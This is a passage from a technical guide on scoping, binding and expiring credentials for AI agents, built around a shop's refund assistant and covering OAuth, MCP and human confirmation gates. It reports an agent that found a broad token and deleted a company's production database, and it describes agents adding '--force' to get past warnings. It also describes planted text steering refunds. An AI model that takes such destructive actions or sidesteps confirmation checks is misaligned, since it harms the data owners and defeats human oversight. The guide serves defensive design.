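| €30 on an order from Ben's customers | No | Yes | No | Refused |

If the shop left out U, the assistant could refund orders from Ben's customers at Ana's request. Without A, a mistake could cost up to €200, even though the shop trusts the assistant with only €50. Without T, planted text could trigger a refund of up to €50 on any order from Ana's 1,200 customers.

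RFC 8693 defines the request and the reply but does not require the issuing server to calculate this intersection. The server determines what the new token permits, and it could copy all of Ana's rights into the token and still follow the standard. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a login standard built on OAuth, would forbid anyone to delegate more rights than they hold. That would keep the assistant within U, but a token could still cover much more than T.

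The issuing server may not have all the information either. The login service has a record of Ana's job and the assistant's limit, while the refund service has a record of which customer placed order 4417. Each service has to enforce the part it can check. As with the row rules, T should come from something other than the model, such as Ana's open ticket. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to turn the agent's task into specific permissions before the agent requests a token, but their draft doesn't cover how to do this.

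The formula also rules out an agent that needs rights its user doesn't have, such as Oracle's agent with the confidential pricing rules. If a separate function calculates the price, that function can have its own token, and the agent's token can stay within the user's rights.

### Why a token should name one service

Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, so any service that receives one could try to use it elsewhere. *RFC 8707* defines the `resource` field, which lets a client state where it intends to use a token. The issuing server can then restrict the token to that service, known as its audience. This restriction is separate from the token's scope, which limits what the token permits.

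Suppose the assistant also sends Ana's customers a message after each refund. Its developers could request one token with two scopes, `refunds:create` and `messages:send`, for both the refund service and the messaging service. That request covers every listed scope at every listed service. The messaging service would then receive a token that also works at the refund service, and an attacker who took over the messaging service could use it to issue refunds. With a separate token for each service, the refund service would reject the one meant for messages.

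A user can approve access to several services at once, even if each needs its own token. In an example from Campbell and colleagues, a user approves access to her calendar and contacts together, and the client then requests a token for each. They also recommend a more specific audience when one service hosts several organisations. If the refund service worked for many shops, a token that named only the service could let one shop's assistant reach another shop's orders.

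A similar choice arises when the refund service calls the payment company. The easiest option for a developer is to forward the assistant's token. If the payment company checks the token's audience, it will reject it. If it accepts tokens meant for the refund service, anyone who steals one can use it directly at the payment company, bypassing the refund service's checks, including the €50 limit. The payment company could also use the token at the refund service.

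The refund service should get its own token for the payment company. It can use token exchange if both rely on the same authorization server. If they don't, Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the refund service first exchange its token for a signed statement about the user and the request, then present that statement to the payment company's authorization server, which issues its own token.

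A single service may consist of many small programs that call one another. An attacker who found an access token in one program's log file could start a new refund with a larger amount. To prevent this, Kasselman and colleagues suggest transaction tokens, each of which carries the details of one transaction. The programs accept such a token only for that transaction, so an attacker cannot change the amount or use the token as an ordinary access token.

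### The Model Context Protocol's rules

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol. When its latest revision came out on 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put downloads of its development kits at more than 400 million a month. In the protocol, the agent's software contains an OAuth client and the program offering the tools acts as a resource server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* and its companion page, *Authorization Security Considerations*, set out these rules:

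| Practice | Status in the July 2026 revision |
|---|---|
| Supporting authorization at all | Optional |
| Naming the intended tool server when requesting a token | Required |
| Rejecting tokens meant for another service | Required |
| Forwarding the client's token to another service | Forbidden |
| Issuing short-lived access tokens | Recommended |
| Requesting only the scopes an operation needs | Recommended |
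| Asking for more rights when a token is too narrow | Recommended |

The protocol's required authorization rules apply only to software that supports authorization, so a tool server that accepts requests from anyone can still comply with the protocol. The rules also cover only servers reached over the web. A server that runs on the user's own machine and exchanges text directly with the agent should instead take its credentials from the environment, usually from settings that the user or developer has placed there. A developer can put a broad database key in those settings without breaking any of these rules.

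Several of the requirements protect the login process. The client must create a secret at the start and present it when exchanging the temporary code for a token, so that an attacker who intercepts the code can't use it. The client must stop if the authorization server doesn't support this method. Another attack tricks a client into sending a code from a legitimate authorization server to a malicious one. To prevent this, if the reply identifies its sender, the client must check that it matches the server it expected. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists a related change in this revision: clients must not reuse credentials from one authorization server with another.

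The protocol leaves the authorization server's internal design to its developers. It does not require the server to identify the agent in an `act` field, or to calculate the intersection of the user's rights, the agent's limit and the task's needs. Ana's shop could follow every required rule and still issue a token that lets the assistant refund any order.

The advice on scopes also has a weakness. A tool server should tell the client which scopes a request needs. If it doesn't, the client uses the server's published list of scopes instead. Under the protocol, this list is meant to contain only the scopes needed for basic use, but if a developer publishes every scope, the client will ask for all of them.

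### Step-up authorization

An agent doesn't need all its rights from the start. In step-up authorization, it begins with a narrow token and requests more access when an action requires it. Suppose Ana's assistant can read orders but not refund them. Under the Model Context Protocol, this would happen:

1. The assistant tries to refund order 4417. The refund service refuses, returning the error `insufficient_scope` and the scope it needs, `refunds:create`.
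2. The assistant's software adds this scope to those it has already requested and asks the authorization server for a new token.
3. The authorization server asks Ana for consent if its rules call for it.
4. The assistant's software retries the refund with the new token. If that fails a few times, it gives up.

In the second step, the software combines the old and new scopes so that the assistant doesn't lose access it still needs, but this means the assistant's rights keep growing. Once Ana has agreed to one refund, the new token covers reading and refunding until it expires, and the software will request both scopes again next time. The shop could avoid this by using token exchange to get a separate token for each refund and having the assistant's software discard it afterwards.

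Ana may not see anything in the third step, because the protocol has the authorization server involve the user only "if necessary". If the shop wants her to decide, it has to configure its login service to ask her. Kasselman and colleagues suggest a standard that lets the authorization server send a notification to her phone, but they note that it fits poorly when the need for consent arises midway through a task. They also insist that a click in the agent's own window does not count as authorization. The click has to lead to a token from the authorization server, because otherwise the refund service has only the agent's claim that Ana agreed.

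### From "may issue refunds" to "up to €30 on order 4417"

A scope is a short label, and the label `refunds:create` permits every refund the service offers. The shop could create a scope for each order and amount, but its login service would then have to recognise an unlimited number of labels. *RFC 9396* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) illustrates the same problem with a bank transfer. A scope can express permission to read a customer's profile, but not to transfer 45 euros to Merchant A.

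Their standard, Rich Authorization Requests, adds a field called `authorization_details`, which can hold structured descriptions of the access requested. The assistant's software can send it in place of `scope`:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "order_refund",
    "locations": ["refund-service"],
    "actions": ["create"],
    "identifier": "order-4417",
    "max_amount": { "currency": "EUR", "value": "30.00" }
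  }
]
```

Only `type` is required. The standard defines some common fields, including `locations`, `actions` and `identifier`, and lets the designers of a service add their own. Here the shop has added `max_amount`. The authorization server must reject a request that has an unknown type or unknown fields, so a misspelled limit causes an error instead of being ignored.

Ana also asked the assistant to delete a duplicate customer record. That permission needs a separate entry, because every action in an entry applies to every kind of data listed there. A single entry listing "refund" and "delete" with "orders" and "customers" would also request permission to delete orders.

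The login service's consent page now shows Ana that she is approving a refund of up to €30 on order 4417. The refund service must then read and enforce these details. The standard does not define `max_amount`, so the service's developers must also decide whether €30 limits each refund or the total. If the service checks each request separately, the assistant could issue several €30 refunds before the token expires. The service should therefore add up the refunds already made under the token, or accept the token only once.

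The extra detail makes the intersection harder to calculate. With scopes, a server can often compare two lists of labels. Lodderstedt and colleagues explain that there is no standard way to decide whether one request with authorization details is for more access than another, because the fields mean different things in different services. Permission to write might include permission to read in one service but not in another. The shop has to write its own comparison for `order_refund`, which would check that the order is the same, that the action was already allowed and that the amount is no higher.

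Clients also have no standard way to find out which details a service expects. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes that services publish descriptions of their types. When a service refuses a request, it could also return the missing details in a form the client can use in its next request. This would let step-up authorization apply to a single refund instead of a whole category, but the proposal is still a draft.

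### Chains of agents

Suppose Ana's assistant does not call the refund service itself but passes the job to a payments agent. The payments agent exchanges the token it received for one it can use at the refund service. RFC 8693 allows the new token to contain the history:

```json
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "support-assistant" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` identifies the agent making the request, and the inner one identifies the agent before it. Services must base their decisions only on the token's main fields and the current actor. According to Jones and colleagues, the earlier actors are listed only for information.

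That rule creates a risk for the shop. Suppose the payments agent may refund up to €500 because the finance department also uses it. If the new token doesn't specify an amount, the refund service will check only Ana's limit of €200 and the payments agent's limit of €500. The payments agent would then be a confused deputy, because the service would allow a refund of €200 although the support assistant that requested it may refund no more than €50.

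To prevent this, the issuing server has to carry the limits forward at each exchange. With agents A₁ to Aₙ in the chain, the effective rights become:

E = U ∩ T ∩ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

Adding an agent can then reduce the rights but never increase them. The server should refuse to issue a token that permits more than the one it received.

The refund service may also want to check the history, in case a compromised agent has hidden or invented an earlier step. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving and validating this history across several exchanges. The paper proposes six versions of a chain, which differ partly in how much of it each recipient may see. A full history helps an investigator, but it can also show an outside company which internal systems the shop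 uses. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a separate `delegation_chain` field, intended to stop agents from gaining rights as access is delegated.

The chain may also pass through several types of token. Existing standards don't identify the actor consistently across them, so *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a single way to do it. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) would add information about the agents to transaction tokens. These proposals overlap, so two companies that adopted different ones might not be able to read each other's chains. *AI Identity* reports that industry guidance and a project at the US standards agency NIST both identify the lack of a standard format as a serious obstacle for businesses.

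None of these four proposals is a finished standard. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and each version expires after six months. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has gone further, since by September 2026 the IETF's working group on identifying software across different systems had adopted it and replaced it with a new working-group draft. The draft combines existing standards instead of inventing a protocol for AI. *WIMSE Interim* (Stride and Richer, 2026), the minutes of a June meeting, records the argument that AI is software, so designers are not starting from scratch. This seems right for most of what Ana's shop needs, since token exchange, audiences and rich authorization requests are already published standards. It is less convincing for long chains between companies, which need rules that the competing drafts are still trying to supply.

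### Whether a token can express a purpose

OAuth was designed for programs whose behaviour developers had largely fixed in advance. When the traveller gives her calendar access to her flights, she can reasonably expect it to read and display them. An agent may use the same permission in many ways, and an ordinary token identifies the user and the client but not the reason for a request. If planted text leads Ana's assistant to refund the wrong order, a token with the scope `refunds:create` will authorise that refund just as it would the one for order 4417.

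*AI Identity* makes a related objection, that OAuth assumes a person is present to give consent and that authority passes only once, from a client to a service. The point about passing on authority is fair, as the problems with chains show. The point about consent is weaker because, as South and colleagues note, OAuth's designers wanted access to continue after the user had gone offline. Ana has to be present when she approves the access, but not each time the assistant uses it. Consent is still difficult because she may have to approve a task before anyone knows which actions it will require.

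South and colleagues propose to put more about the task into the credentials. Their system uses three tokens:

- The user's ID token identifies Ana, much as in an ordinary login.
- The agent's ID token identifies the assistant and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token links the other two and authorizes the assistant to act for Ana. She signs it, and it contains conditions such as an expiry time.

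The delegation token can also include a summary of the agent's goal and the limits on what it may do. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that can read only text logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it a patient's full record, including a video from a specialist, and the doctor overlooks a note saying that the agent did not use the whole record. If the credentials had described the agent's limitations, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

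A description of the goal helps only if the receiving service can act on it. The refund service could read "resolve the complaint about order 4417", but it would need human judgment or another language model to decide whether a refund served that goal. South and colleagues consider natural language too ambiguous to enforce by itself, and advise using structured limits on data and services as the foundation. Under their approach, Ana could describe the limits in ordinary words, a model would translate them into precise rules, and she would check the rules before they took effect.

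They acknowledge that a user may miss a mistake in the translation, and that planted text could lead the model to write rules that are too generous. They leave for future research the question of how reliably models translate such instructions. The approach also depends on the refund service enforcing the rules it receives.

*Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) is a draft that would extend existing tokens with structured fields for an agent's task and operating limits. Software can check these fields more easily than a written goal, but the check cannot establish that an action is a good idea. For example, a token might permit a €30 refund on order 4417 even if the customer has already received a replacement.

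For a small task, the shop can answer most of the objection without putting a purpose in the token. If the token allows only one refund of up to €30 on order 4417, the assistant can do little else with it. The objection is stronger when Ana asks the assistant to "deal with today's complaints", because nobody can list the necessary refunds before the assistant has read the messages. The shop could start with a token that only reads orders and have the assistant request each refund separately. A person or trusted software would then have to decide whether each request fits what Ana wanted.

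## How narrow and how short-lived a credential should be

The token for Ana's refund lasts five minutes, so most developers would call it a short-lived token. But lifetime is only one of four properties that determine how much harm a credential can do in the wrong hands:

| Property | What it determines | Harm it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | When the credential stops working by itself | Use of a credential that somebody stole or left in a file some time ago |
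| Scope | Which actions and data it covers | The damage from any use, including the agent's own mistakes |
| Binding | Who can use it, or from where | Use by a thief who has copied it |
| Revocability | Whether and how fast the owner can cancel it | Further use after somebody notices a problem |

A credential can be strong on one property and weak on the others. A five-minute token might allow the deletion of every customer record, and a key that only allows reading the shop's returns policy might never expire. When the agent itself makes the mistake, scope provides most of the protection. The agent rightfully holds a valid token, so binding and expiry don't stop it, and revocation helps only if somebody notices in time.

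### How long a stolen credential stays useful

If a thief is equally likely to steal a credential at any moment in its lifetime L, the thief has an average of L/2 to use it before it expires. That is 2.5 minutes for a five-minute token and 45 days, about 26,000 times as long, for a 90-day key.

Individual cases differ from the average. A thief who can read a log file as programs write to it will get each new token soon after it is issued. An old backup will contain only expired tokens, but any permanent keys in it may still work.

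Revocation can shorten the period. If the owner cancels the credential after a time D, and D is less than L, the thief has this much time on average:

D − D²/(2L)

If a 90-day key is equally likely to be stolen at any point in its life, the thief can use it for an average of 45 days, or 11.2 days if the owner cancels it 12 days after the theft. Cancelling a five-minute token adds little protection, because the owner will rarely notice the theft before the token expires. Cancellation also may not take effect immediately. A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will accept a cancelled token until it expires, so the service has to check with the issuer on every request to prevent this.

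A token's lifetime is also a poor measure of some kinds of harm. Copying a large database may take hours, but a single request can delete it. If the deletion takes nine seconds, a thief who steals a five-minute token at a random point in its lifetime has enough time to finish the deletion in 97% of cases.

### Refresh tokens

If Ana had to log in every five minutes, she would soon stop using the assistant. Many authorization servers therefore also issue a refresh token, which can be exchanged for new access tokens without another login. Someone who steals a refresh token that lasts 90 days can keep getting new five-minute access tokens for 45 days on average, so the short lifetime of each access token doesn't protect the shop against that theft.

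Refresh tokens have some advantages over a 90-day key. The software sends them only to the authorization server, so other services can't leak them. The server can also refuse a renewal, so if the shop blocks the assistant at noon, its last access token will expire by 12:05.

OAuth adds a further protection for software that has its own credential, such as a program on the shop's server. As Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) explain in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, this software must authenticate itself whenever it uses a refresh token, so a thief needs both the token and the software's credential. This helps if the token leaks through a log file, but much less if the thief breaks into the server where the software keeps both.

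### Binding a token to its holder

DPoP, the standard that Fett and colleagues wrote, makes a copied access token useless by itself. It relies on a pair of keys. The holder signs messages with a private key, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. For Ana's refund, it would work like this:

1. The assistant's software creates the two keys and keeps the private one.
2. It asks the login service for a token and attaches a signed statement, called a proof, that contains the public key.
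3. The login service checks the signature and issues a token that contains a fingerprint of the public key.
4. The software sends the token to the refund service with a new proof. This proof contains the request's type and web address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token.
5. The refund service checks the signature and compares the public key with the fingerprint in the token. It also checks that the proof is recent and matches this request and this token. If any check fails, it refuses the refund.

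Someone who copies only the token can't sign a valid proof. If they also copy a proof, they can reuse it only at the same address, and only for the seconds or minutes before the service treats it as too old. The service can also remember each proof's identifier and reject repeats, but this is difficult when several servers share an address without sharing a record of identifiers.

The proof doesn't cover the body of the request, which would normally contain the order number and amount. An attacker who could alter the request in transit could therefore change the amount without invalidating the proof. The standard relies on the encrypted connection to prevent this.

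DPoP gives much weaker protection if an attacker can run code inside the assistant's software. Secure hardware can stop the attacker from copying the private key, but the attacker's code can still use the key to sign requests while the software is online. It can also sign proofs with future dates for the attacker to use later. A service can block these by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value it recently supplied, though this occasionally adds an extra exchange of messages. If the service does not require that value, a short token lifetime still limits the damage, because each future-dated proof works with only one access token.

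DPoP doesn't stop prompt injection, because the assistant's software signs unwanted requests too.

An organization that adopts DPoP should also test whether each service enforces it. Fett and colleagues expect a service that doesn't support the standard to accept the token as an ordinary one, without requiring a proof.

### Keeping credentials away from the model

An agent that can run commands may be able to read the files and settings where the surrounding software keeps its credentials, even if the token is attached outside the model. The shop can make those credentials harder for the agent to reach.

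One way to keep a credential away from the assistant is to use a broker, a separate program that holds the credential and makes the call itself. The assistant sends the broker a request to refund €30 on order 4417 and gets back only the result. An attacker who takes over the assistant's machine finds no credential for the payment company there. The attacker can still send requests to the broker, so the broker has to check the user, the order and the amount. Without those checks, it becomes a confused deputy, a program that can be tricked into misusing its permissions.

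A token vault stores credentials, but the agent's software makes the API calls. Auth0, which sells login services, offers a vault that keeps refresh tokens for outside services such as Google Calendar and Slack. When an agent needs to read Ana's calendar, its software exchanges an Auth0 token for a new Google access token, then calls Google directly. If Ana withdraws her consent, later exchanges fail until she consents again.

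The agent's software never holds Google's refresh token, but it may hold a refresh token from Auth0. A thief who stole that token and could impersonate the application could get new Google tokens from the vault. With the vault, though, the shop can cut off access to every connected service in one place.

For databases, the shop can go further and have no permanent password for the agent to find. HashiCorp sells Vault, a program that manages credentials. Lynch and Panchal, in *Secure AI agent authentication using HashiCorp Vault dynamic secrets*, describe this process:

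1. The user logs in, and the application receives a token that lists the groups the user belongs to.
2. The agent's software exchanges it for a token that identifies both the user and the agent.
3. The tool server, the program that runs the agent's tools, checks this token and presents it to Vault.
4. Vault looks up what the user's groups may do and creates a temporary database account with those rights.
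5. The tool server runs the query and returns the result to the agent. Vault removes the account when its time runs out.

The model never receives the database password or a direct connection. The logs also link each temporary account to a user. Lynch and Panchal contrast this with a shared account whose password changes regularly. Several sessions may use the same password for that account, and it is harder to tell who did what.

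A temporary account can still be too broad. In one example, a user named Bob asks for a list of all products, and Vault creates an account that can both read and write. In a sample token exchange, the software requests permission to read products, but the token it receives also permits writing and deleting. These are only illustrations, but a real shop could easily copy the pattern. It would be safer to define a read-only role for questions and a separate role for changes.

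Ana's shop would still need its row policy, because Vault assigns rights by group and every support clerk is in the same one. The shop could make each temporary account a member of the `assistant` role so the policy applies to it. If trusted code also recorded which clerk each account belonged to, the policy could identify Ana by her account instead of by a setting that the model's SQL can change.

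Vaults and brokers have a drawback in common. They gather many credentials in one place, so a single break-in can expose all of them.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift, made by Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites. It stored OAuth tokens for its customers' accounts with other services, such as Salesforce, which businesses use to manage customer records. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the security firm Mandiant investigated and found that an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, between March and June 2025. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens.

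The intruder used them to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 to 18 August, according to Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The theft involved no planted text or mistake by the agent.

Short-lived access tokens would not have ended the ten-day campaign, because the intruder had also taken refresh tokens, which can be used to get new access tokens. On 20 August, 12 days after the first known misuse, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which are long-lived passwords for programs, had to revoke those keys themselves at each service.

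Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable any other credentials the intruder had stolen. Larsen and colleagues found that the intruder had searched the exported data for passwords and cloud access keys. Any found there would keep working until their owners replaced them. Narrow access did limit the damage in Google Workspace, where the intruder read email in a few accounts but could reach only those that their owners had connected to Drift, not other accounts at the same company.

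*The Salesloft incident* (2025), by the identity company Okta, reports that someone tried to use a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce account. The attempts failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. This is one company's account of its own defences, but it is good evidence that binding a token to approved addresses can stop a thief who already has a valid one. Okta also avoided harm when attackers stole tokens from another supplier, Gainsight, that autumn. Its report on that case, *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), is weaker evidence because it mentions no attempt to use Okta's tokens.

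Few companies had such restrictions. CyberScoop explains that setting them up is often slow manual work and needs support from every supplier involved. Okta says many services don't offer them.

Okta also recommends DPoP, which it sells support for, but it is less clear that DPoP would have stopped this theft. If Drift had kept its private keys beside its tokens, the intruder could have taken both. The standard also doesn't tie refresh tokens to a DPoP key for programs with their own credentials, because those programs already have to authenticate. An intruder with Drift's refresh tokens and client credentials could therefore have requested new access tokens bound to the intruder's own key. A restriction on internet addresses at Salesforce would still have blocked those tokens, unless the intruder sent the requests through Drift's own systems.

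### The PocketOS deletion

At PocketOS, the agent used a token from its own user's files. The founder and the hosting company describe that token differently.

Jer Crane, the founder, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that he had created the token to add and remove web domains. He did not know that it could also delete stored data. He complained that Railway, the hosting company, offered no way to limit a token to certain operations, environments or resources, so every token was "effectively root", meaning it had full control.

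In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replied that the credential was a long-lived account token, the broadest kind. He said narrower tokens existed, including ones limited to one project or environment, but conceded that Railway had not made the choice obvious.

The two accounts can describe the same token, since Crane explains why he made it and Abdelwahab explains what it permitted. They conflict on whether Crane could have limited it to an environment or project. Crane's complaint about operations largely stands, because Abdelwahab says that project tokens restrict where they work but doesn't say that they restrict what they can do there. In his account, only OAuth, which Railway designed for outside applications, offers detailed permissions. If the domains belonged to the production project, a project token might also have allowed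 the deletion. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains.

The deletion took nine seconds, so no practical token lifetime would have interrupted it. Expiry could have prevented the deletion if the token had stopped working soon after Crane finished with the domains, before the agent found it in the file. But this would not have helped if the file had also held a refresh token, or if the agent had been given its own fresh token with the same rights. Narrow scope would have prevented the deletion in all of these cases.

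Binding the token to an address or a signing key would probably not have helped much either. The agent was running on the machine where the token was stored, so its requests would have come from an approved address, and it might have been able to use any signing key there. No one could have revoked the token in nine seconds, either.

PocketOS got its data back two days later, according to Mallett (2026) in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*. Railway has since changed its API so that deleted data stays recoverable for 48 hours, as was already the case for deletions made on its website. For agents, Railway recommends its own tool server, which uses short-lived tokens, stores none on the user's disk and lets users choose which projects to share. An agent can still misuse any of the server's fixed tools that change or delete something, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming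 that these tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

### How common static keys are

PocketOS's token was a static key, which works until someone replaces or cancels it. Tool servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) often rely on such keys. In *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, Skverer (2025) examined more than 5,200 open-source servers for the security company Astrix and found that 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on static keys and 8.5% used OAuth. Astrix also reports that 79% of the API keys reached the server through environment variables, settings that a program reads when it starts.

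Later studies examined servers running on the internet. Their results differ widely:

| Study | Servers | No authentication | Static key or token | OAuth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) | 7,973 | 40.55% | 29.00% | 30.45% |
| *Exposed by Design* (2026) | 414 | No separate figure | No separate figure | 8.2% |

These figures can't show a trend, because the studies covered different groups of servers and measured different things. Skverer looked at the credentials that servers need, which often give access to another company's service. The two later studies covered how a client logs in to the tool server itself. A server can require OAuth from its clients and still use a static key for the database behind it.

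Static keys still seem to be common. In the larger study, 49% of the servers with any authentication used them. Some servers, though, have more basic problems to fix before adopting expiring tokens. *Exposed by Design* found 687 tools that required no credential and, judging by their names and descriptions, could run commands on the server's machine. Some of the static tokens it documented were empty or easy to guess.

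Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) notes that many tools need a static API key because the service they connect to doesn't support OAuth, and that these keys often end up in insecure configuration files. A broker can't make such a key expire, but it can keep the key off the agent's machine and limit what the agent does with it. Using OAuth doesn't guarantee short-lived access either, since the tokens the intruder took from Drift were OAuth tokens.

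### Tasks that run without the user

Suppose Ana asks the assistant at 5 p.m. to work through 40 refund requests overnight. A five-minute token will expire long before the assistant finishes, and she won't be there to approve another. The assistant could use a refresh token to get new ones. The July 2026 revision of MCP explains how clients can request a refresh token from some authorization servers, and Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, expects agents to need them for work that continues after the user has left. But the assistant would then hold a long-lived credential all night.

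It would be safer for a broker to store Ana's permission as a list of the 40 orders, a maximum refund for each and an end time of 8 a.m. The broker could then get a new token for each refund and make the call itself. Before each refund, it should check that Ana still works at the shop and still handles that customer. If planted text takes over the assistant at midnight, the attacker has eight hours but can issue only the refunds left on the list.

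Emerson (2026), in *User-Mediated Credential Delivery as a Complementary Authorization Primitive for AI Agents*, proposes that the user log in to a service, choose in advance what the agent may do and for how long, and receive a code to give the agent. The agent trades the code for a limited access token. The service checks the token with its issuer on every call, so the user can cancel it at any time. Planted text can't grant the agent more rights, because only the user can create a new code.

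The proposal is an individual draft by a vendor with a patent pending. If the user pastes the code into the agent's chat, the model can read it, and planted text might lead the model to reveal it. Emerson recommends that each code work only once and expire after about 15 minutes. This reduces the risk, but a thief who used the code first would still get the access token.

A job that runs without a user, such as adding up the day's refunds, doesn't need a refresh token. The program can prove its own identity at the start of each run and get a new token. But if it uses a password from a configuration file to do this, that password is a static key. Some hosting platforms remove the need for a stored password by confirming the identity of the programs they run.

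### The cost of frequent renewal

Shorter lifetimes mean more work for the authorization server and make agents more dependent on it. The table assumes that software renews each token only when it expires:

| Token lifetime | Average use left after theft | Tokens per agent in eight hours | Agents that lose access during a ten-minute outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 8 | 17% |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 96 | All |
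| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 480 | All |

Shortening a token's lifetime from an hour to five minutes cuts average exposure by 27.5 minutes but requires 88 more tokens per agent over eight hours. Shortening it again to one minute cuts exposure by only another two minutes and requires 384 more tokens. Lynch and Panchal warn that temporary database accounts also have drawbacks, because they require additional database connections and the agent's tools stop working if Vault is unavailable.

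Expiry in the middle of a task can also cause mistakes. If the token expires after the assistant has refunded order 4417 but before it has deleted the duplicate record, the assistant's software has to renew the token and continue with the deletion. If it starts the task over, the customer may get two refunds. To prevent this, the software can attach the same reference number to every attempt at the same refund, and the refund service can pay only once for each number.

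For an action like this, accepting each token only once matters more than shaving minutes off its lifetime.

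## Which actions should wait for a person

Even with narrow permissions and a token for a single refund, Ana's assistant can make a mistake. The customer may already have received a replacement for order 4417, or the two records that look like duplicates may belong to a father and son with the same name. Ana can catch such mistakes if the shop adds a confirmation gate, a point at which software holds a tool call until a person approves or refuses it. For the refund, it works like this:

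1. The model writes a call to refund €30 on order 4417.
2. The surrounding program compares the call with the shop's rules, finds that it needs approval, and stores it without running it.
3. The program shows Ana the function and its arguments.
4. If she approves, the program runs the call. If she refuses or doesn't answer in time, it drops the call and tells the model.

In *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, the usual fallback is also to block the call when nobody answers. According to UT Austin's slides, an unattended agent has no one to ask unless its developers build a way to do so. The shop therefore can't assume that an overnight refund job will stop and wait.

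Ana can oversee the assistant at other times too, but she decides something different each time:

| Form of oversight | When Ana decides | What she decides | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent at connection | When she links the assistant to the refund service | Whether it may issue refunds at all | It refunds the wrong order |
| Approval of a plan | Before the task starts | Whether the steps sound right | A step turns out differently from the plan |
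| Confirmation gate | Just before a call runs | Whether this call should run | She overlooks an error |
| Review after the fact | After the call has run | Whether to correct it | The money has already gone |

According to OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the company's coding agent, Codex, asks the user for permission before it first uses an app, and the user can choose "Always allow". Codex may also ask before a sensitive or disruptive action. Permission to use an app is not approval of each action in it, so a user who always allows a mail program has not approved any particular email.

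Telling a model to ask first doesn't guarantee approval, because the model still decides when to ask. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes training the model to follow a confirmation policy, which developers can customise and supply as text. This is useful for an agent that works by clicking on a screen. Fixed rules can't easily distinguish a click on "OK" that closes a window from one that pays an invoice, because both look the same to the surrounding software. But if the model wrongly decides that a click doesn't need approval, nothing else stops it.

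An agent can answer some confirmation prompts itself. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that when a warning stops a database command, the error message often includes the option that skips the warning, such as `--force`. An agent trying to finish its task will add that option. A person's approval therefore has to come through a channel that the agent can't use.

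### What a gate assumes

A gate prevents an unwanted action only if all of these are true:

1. The person sees what will run.
2. The person can judge whether they want it.
3. The person pays attention.
4. A refusal stops the action.

A prompt that reads "Allow refund_order?" fails on the first point because it leaves out the order and the amount. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends showing a tool's inputs to the user before the call, partly to prevent data leaks. If planted text led the assistant to put strangers' addresses in a reply, Ana could then see them. The approval must also apply to exactly the call she saw.

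Ana can judge a refund because she knows the customer and the shop's policy, but she probably can't judge a page of SQL. AWS recommends giving reviewers the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences, with the key factors highlighted. The reasoning may be unreliable, because planted text that misled the model can also shape its explanation. The program should take the facts it shows Ana, such as earlier refunds on the order, directly from the database.

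Attention is a limited resource, and AWS warns that sending every action to a reviewer produces rubber-stamp approvals.

Refusing an action doesn't prevent it if the assistant can do the same thing another way. Suppose Ana refuses a deletion, but the assistant can also run commands on a machine that stores the database password. The assistant could use that password to delete the record without her approval. Requiring approval therefore works only if the assistant's access to credentials is also limited.

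### Choosing the actions

The shop can decide which actions should wait for Ana's approval by asking whether it could undo the action, how much damage a mistake could do, who else the action would affect, and whether anything would leave the organisation.

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Extent | Others affected | Leaves the shop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft reply | Yes | One draft | Nobody | No |
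| Delete a duplicate record | Only from a backup | One record | One customer | No |
| Refund €30 | Not reliably | €30 | One customer | Yes, money |
| Email an offer to all Ana's customers | No | 1,200 messages | 1,200 people | Yes, messages |

Published schemes use similar criteria. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) classify actions by reversibility and impact. They warn that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are a burden to maintain. Under the scheme in UT Austin's slides, an agent can read files and make reversible local edits automatically, but it needs exact approval for emails and grades, and a second person or an emergency procedure for deleting data.

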